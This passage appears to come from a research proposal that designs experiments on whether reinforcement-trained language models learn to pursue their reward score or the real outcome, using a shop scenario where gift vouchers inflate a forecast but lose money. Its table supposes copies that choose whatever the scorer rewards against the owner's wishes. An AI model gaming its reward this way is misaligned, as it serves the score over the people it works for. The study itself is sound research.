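4. Each copy then faces unfamiliar choices from the same saved mornings. For example, it can sell half-price gift vouchers, which raise this month's sales but lose money when customers redeem them, or offer free repairs, which cost money now but keep customers.
5. The developer separately asks which option brings more profit and which brings a higher forecast. Only choices that the model understands count.

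The developer then changes what each copy believes about its scoring, using the document method from the o3 study, and repeats the choices. In one version, the scorer uses the forecast while the owner wants yearly profit. In a second, the scorer uses yearly profit while the owner wants high sales this month because she is about to sell the shop. A third version receives no documents.

| What the model pursues | No documents | Scorer uses forecast, owner wants profit | Scorer uses profit, owner wants sales |
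|---|---|---|---|
| The year's profit | Repairs | Repairs | Repairs |
| The score | Whichever it thinks the scorer rewards | Vouchers | Repairs |
| First-month sales | Vouchers | Vouchers | Vouchers |
| The owner's wishes | Probably repairs | Repairs | Vouchers |
| Habits | Whichever resembles its training | No change | No change |

A habit could look like a fixed goal in any single choice, so the developer should make the model many kinds of offers and check whether some of its choices predict the rest, as Brown and Young did.

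Comparing the three copies tests the claims about training. If models learn to pursue whatever their reward measured, then in every version the copy trained on outcomes will choose repairs and the copy trained on forecasts will choose vouchers. If reinforcement learning produces score-seeking whatever the reward, all three copies will change their choices when the documents change, which would mean that waiting for the real outcome doesn't prevent score-seeking. If models can learn a long-term goal from short episodes, the copy trained on forecasts will choose repairs throughout, even though the year's profit never affected its updates. The copy trained with a critic should resemble the copy trained on outcomes if accurate value estimates are enough for a model to learn to pursue the outcome, and the copy trained on forecasts if learning this requires the real outcome.

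Rohin Shah predicts that a model's goals extend about as far into the future as the outcomes it was trained on. Testing this requires one more option, with a benefit that arrives in month 18. If he is right, a copy trained on one year's profit should ignore that benefit.

The developer would have to set the reward amounts carefully. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between earlier and later rewards. Most chose the later reward almost always or almost never, whatever its size. Qwen3-4B chose a later reward of $100,000 in 96.9% of cases and one of $300,000 in all cases, while GPT-5.4 chose them in 62.5% and 100% of cases. The developer would see differences between training methods only near the amount at which a model's choice starts to change.

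With 200 choices in each condition, a 10-point difference between two copies would be about twice its standard error. But all of one copy's choices come from a single training run, so the developer should repeat each kind of training several times. Further runs could include the vouchers in 2% of training rollouts. That much variety taught CoinRun agents to pursue the coin, and these runs would show whether it also teaches a model in the shop to pursue the forecast.
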